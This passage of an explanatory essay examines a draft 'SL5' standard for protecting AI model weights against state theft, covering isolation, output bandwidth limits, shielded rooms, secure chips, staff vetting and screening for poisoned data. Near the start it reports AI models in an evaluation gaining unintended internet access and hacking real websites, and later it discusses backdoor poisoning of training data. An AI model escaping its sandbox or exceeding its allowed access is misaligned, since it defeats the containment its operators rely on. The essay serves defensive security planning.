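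This would slow almost everything. Researchers would lose outside software services and have to wait for approval before running a new program on the model itself. An engineer who can now try ten small changes in an afternoon might manage one.

Isolation is also easy to get wrong. According to thezvi, AI models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Anthropic presumably guards its model weights better than its evaluations, but a company can believe for a long time that it has closed a connection when it has not.

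### The limit on outgoing data

The draft also requires a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights cannot get out quickly even if every other defence fails. The limit relies on the size of the weights, the one thing that makes them naturally easier to protect than ideas.

It is hard to set the limit low enough to stop a thief but high enough for the model to be useful. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the line out of the enclave carries 100 kilobits a second. A thief using the whole line would need about two and a half years to copy them out. But at four bytes per token, the line would carry only about 3,100 tokens a second, enough for some 60 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second.

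A company that wanted 10,000 agents at that speed would need a line of 16 megabits a second, and a thief could send the weights through it in less than six days. That would displace all the agents' work, and somebody would notice. A thief who used only 5 per cent of the line would need nearly four months, and would still be inside the isolated network, with the outer boundary to cross. The company could also compress the agents' text and lower the limit to match. These speeds are illustrative, but automated research, the use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, weakens their best defence.

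Training across several sites is even harder. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, but machines training a model together constantly exchange updates about as large as the model. Any data above the limit would have to travel between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could, for example, exchange updates by courier once a day, but they accept that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. If so, a company would need one very large site with enough electricity for the whole run, which could take years to build.

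For smaller transfers between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a state that had planted a flaw in one would still have to get past the other. This would have defeated the kind of tap the NSA and GCHQ used on Google's cables. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can be safe from a leading state, and ask for evidence either way.

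### Shielded buildings and chips that exclude their host

Anyone using the isolated network, including a researcher in a San Francisco office, would have to work in a room built to the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell. The room has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that a stranger cannot follow them in.

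Computers give off stray radio signals from which a skilled listener can sometimes reconstruct data, and metal shielding keeps these signals in. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which reduces the signals' power by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth. Together these measures make it much harder to listen from outside, plant a device or attach one of the cheap circuit boards that have defeated confidential computing.

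They are expensive mainly because they are hard to add later, so a company has to choose the site, design the building's shell and order the equipment before it knows how urgently it will need them. Foreign suppliers add another risk. According to the study that TIME described, China makes most of the world's generators and transformers for data centres and might delay deliveries to American sites.

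The chips take even longer. The draft calls for AI accelerators that can block the rest of the server from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send one another, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Even a hostile administrator who controlled the whole server couldn't read the weights on such chips, so an AI company would depend much less on the honesty of whoever runs the machines.

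Nobody sells a chip that does all of this. Chipmakers would have to add these features before finishing a design, so an AI company has to ask for them years in advance and may have to wait for a later generation of chips. It could ask only a few suppliers, whose other customers may not want to pay for protection against a state.

Even if a chip ran only approved code, an attacker might be able to extract the weights by running permitted operations in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to have the chip's built-in software check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the server's main processor. The other is for the company to combine many operations into larger programs and approve only those it has verified. The company would not need the chip maker's help for this, but its engineers would have more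 work each time they changed the model.

### Vetting staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one American officials complete for a security clearance. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews employees and their references. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth, who are responsible for the model weights, accept restrictions on where they may work after they leave. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

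Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. They must also escort everyone else, including repair staff. This is stricter than Microsoft's "digital escort" arrangement. But few people know the weights well enough to guard them, and watching technicians takes time away from their own work.

Vetting is meant to stop a state from planting a candidate or recruiting someone with debts or secrets. A private company can check criminal records and call former employers, but it cannot normally find out that a candidate's old university friend is an intelligence officer, because only another intelligence service is likely to know. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether it can ever be good enough for SL5 without government involvement. Strict rules may also drive away researchers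 who could earn as much at a company that does not ask about their personal travel.

### Screening what comes in

An isolated network still needs new data and software, and a state could hide an attack in either. The draft requires the company to hold everything from outside in a physically separate area until automated tools have examined it. People then review what the tools flag.

The automatic tools have to be very good, because people could read only a tiny part of the data. Suppose a training set contains 15 billion documents and a state has poisoned 250 of them, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Reviewers who read 150,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 250, and might not recognise it.

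No such tools exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, and that it is uncertain whether researchers will make the necessary breakthroughs. The holding area would keep a poisoned file away from the models while someone examined it, but it would also delay every harmless file, and it would not help if the examiner missed the poisoning. For this reason, SL5 as drafted would probably do more to prevent the theft of a model than its sabotage.

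### Whether a company can hold out at all

On an internet forum, a commenter called jbash said that a company could not protect itself against a top state. The person who replied counted an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding out for two years as success, and did not claim that a company could hold out forever.

That goal is sensible because stolen AI loses value quickly. At the pace of improvement between 2012 and 2023, a state using methods two years older than its rival's needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result, so even a defence that eventually fails can preserve most of an AI company's lead.

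Even a company that met the goal would face a 5 to 11 per cent chance of theft each year. If three companies had models of similar quality and each met the goal independently, the chance that a state would steal from at least one of them within two years would be between 27 and 49 per cent. A government that wanted to keep a capability from a rival would need all three to do considerably better than the goal.

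The history of government secrets gives jbash's view some support. The NSA has vetted staff, guarded buildings and isolated networks, but it still lost a large collection of documents to one contractor, Edward Snowden. A company that copied all these measures could expect similar losses. However, a limit on outgoing data protects weights much better than documents. On this evidence, a company has a reasonable chance of protecting its weights against a top state for a while, but a much poorer chance of protecting the ideas in its researchers' heads.

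Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation, so they do not promise success either. Their target is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. A company would therefore prepare the buildings, chips and vetted staff now, but could put off the slower way of working until it thought the danger justified it.

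That date may be too late. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI might build its own successor within one or two years. If either forecast is right, the models that most need SL5 will exist before SL5 is ready. Six months is also a long time for a company to leave a model exposed after recognising its value.

Others think a company could reach this level but that it is unrealistic to expect one to commit to it alone. This is close to Anthropic's position since February, when it stopped promising to pause if it could not protect its models adequately. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that AI companies need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, and that these steps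 could slow the development of their models. A company that took them while its competitors did not might fall behind.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also worked at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A legal requirement would largely solve the problem of competition between American companies, because it would slow all of them down. It would not slow Chinese companies, but they would find it harder to benefit from stolen American models.

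### The price of government help

A government can give an AI company security help that the company cannot buy. Rosen wants the American government to share its classified threat assessments and its own security experts with AI companies. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defences, in a joint report on Chinese AI models that has a classified annex. An AI company's security staff would need clearances to read such an annex.

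AI companies can also get help by hiring former intelligence officers, who know, as few others do, how a foreign service would approach an engineer. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These hires may also have friends and loyalties at their old agency. That is no reason to suspect any of them, but a company that worries about every state, including its own, would apply the same controls to them as to anyone else.

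A home state gains little new access by warning a company about foreign hackers, since most of the information flows to the company. It gains much more by vetting the company's staff. To get a clearance, the people who guard the weights would have to tell the government about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. They would lose their jobs if the government withdrew the clearance. An agency that wanted covert help would therefore know which employees to approach and how to put pressure on them.

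Requiring clearances would also limit who can guard the weights, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. If every approver needed one, the company could no longer spread approval across several countries to make coercion harder. It would also be unable to use many foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the AI workforce.

The American government already has legal power over Anthropic and OpenAI, and government help would make that power easier to use in secret. This is because people with clearances are used to keeping quiet about what they see and can go to prison if they talk.

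Some of this would also help foreign intelligence services. They could use a government file on everyone who can release the weights of an American model to choose whom to approach, and the file would probably be as tempting a target as Google's database of surveillance orders.

A company can accept some kinds of government help without accepting others. The SL5 draft borrows the government's rules for secure rooms but lets the company's own head of security approve them, and it replaces clearances with the company's own vetting. Thiergart and colleagues mention three ways to involve the government if that proves too weak: arrangements for sharing information, classified contracts and new laws. Sharing information would reduce a company's independence the least. A classified contract could let its staff get clearances, but would also make the government an important customer with a say in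 how the company runs.

A law could require strong protection and have independent auditors check it, so that no agency would need to hold the employees' files or enter the enclave. But auditors could not supply the secret intelligence that makes government vetting better than private vetting.

How much it matters that an AI company relies on the US government for help with security depends on which states the company and its customers fear. An American bank that uses Claude would probably welcome help that kept Chinese spies out. A French ministry that uses Claude might be better protected against China but more exposed to the United States. A French AI company could ask its own government for help, but France has fewer resources than the United States for resisting an OC5 operation (a top-priority attack by one of the most capable states), and the company would still depend on American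 chips.
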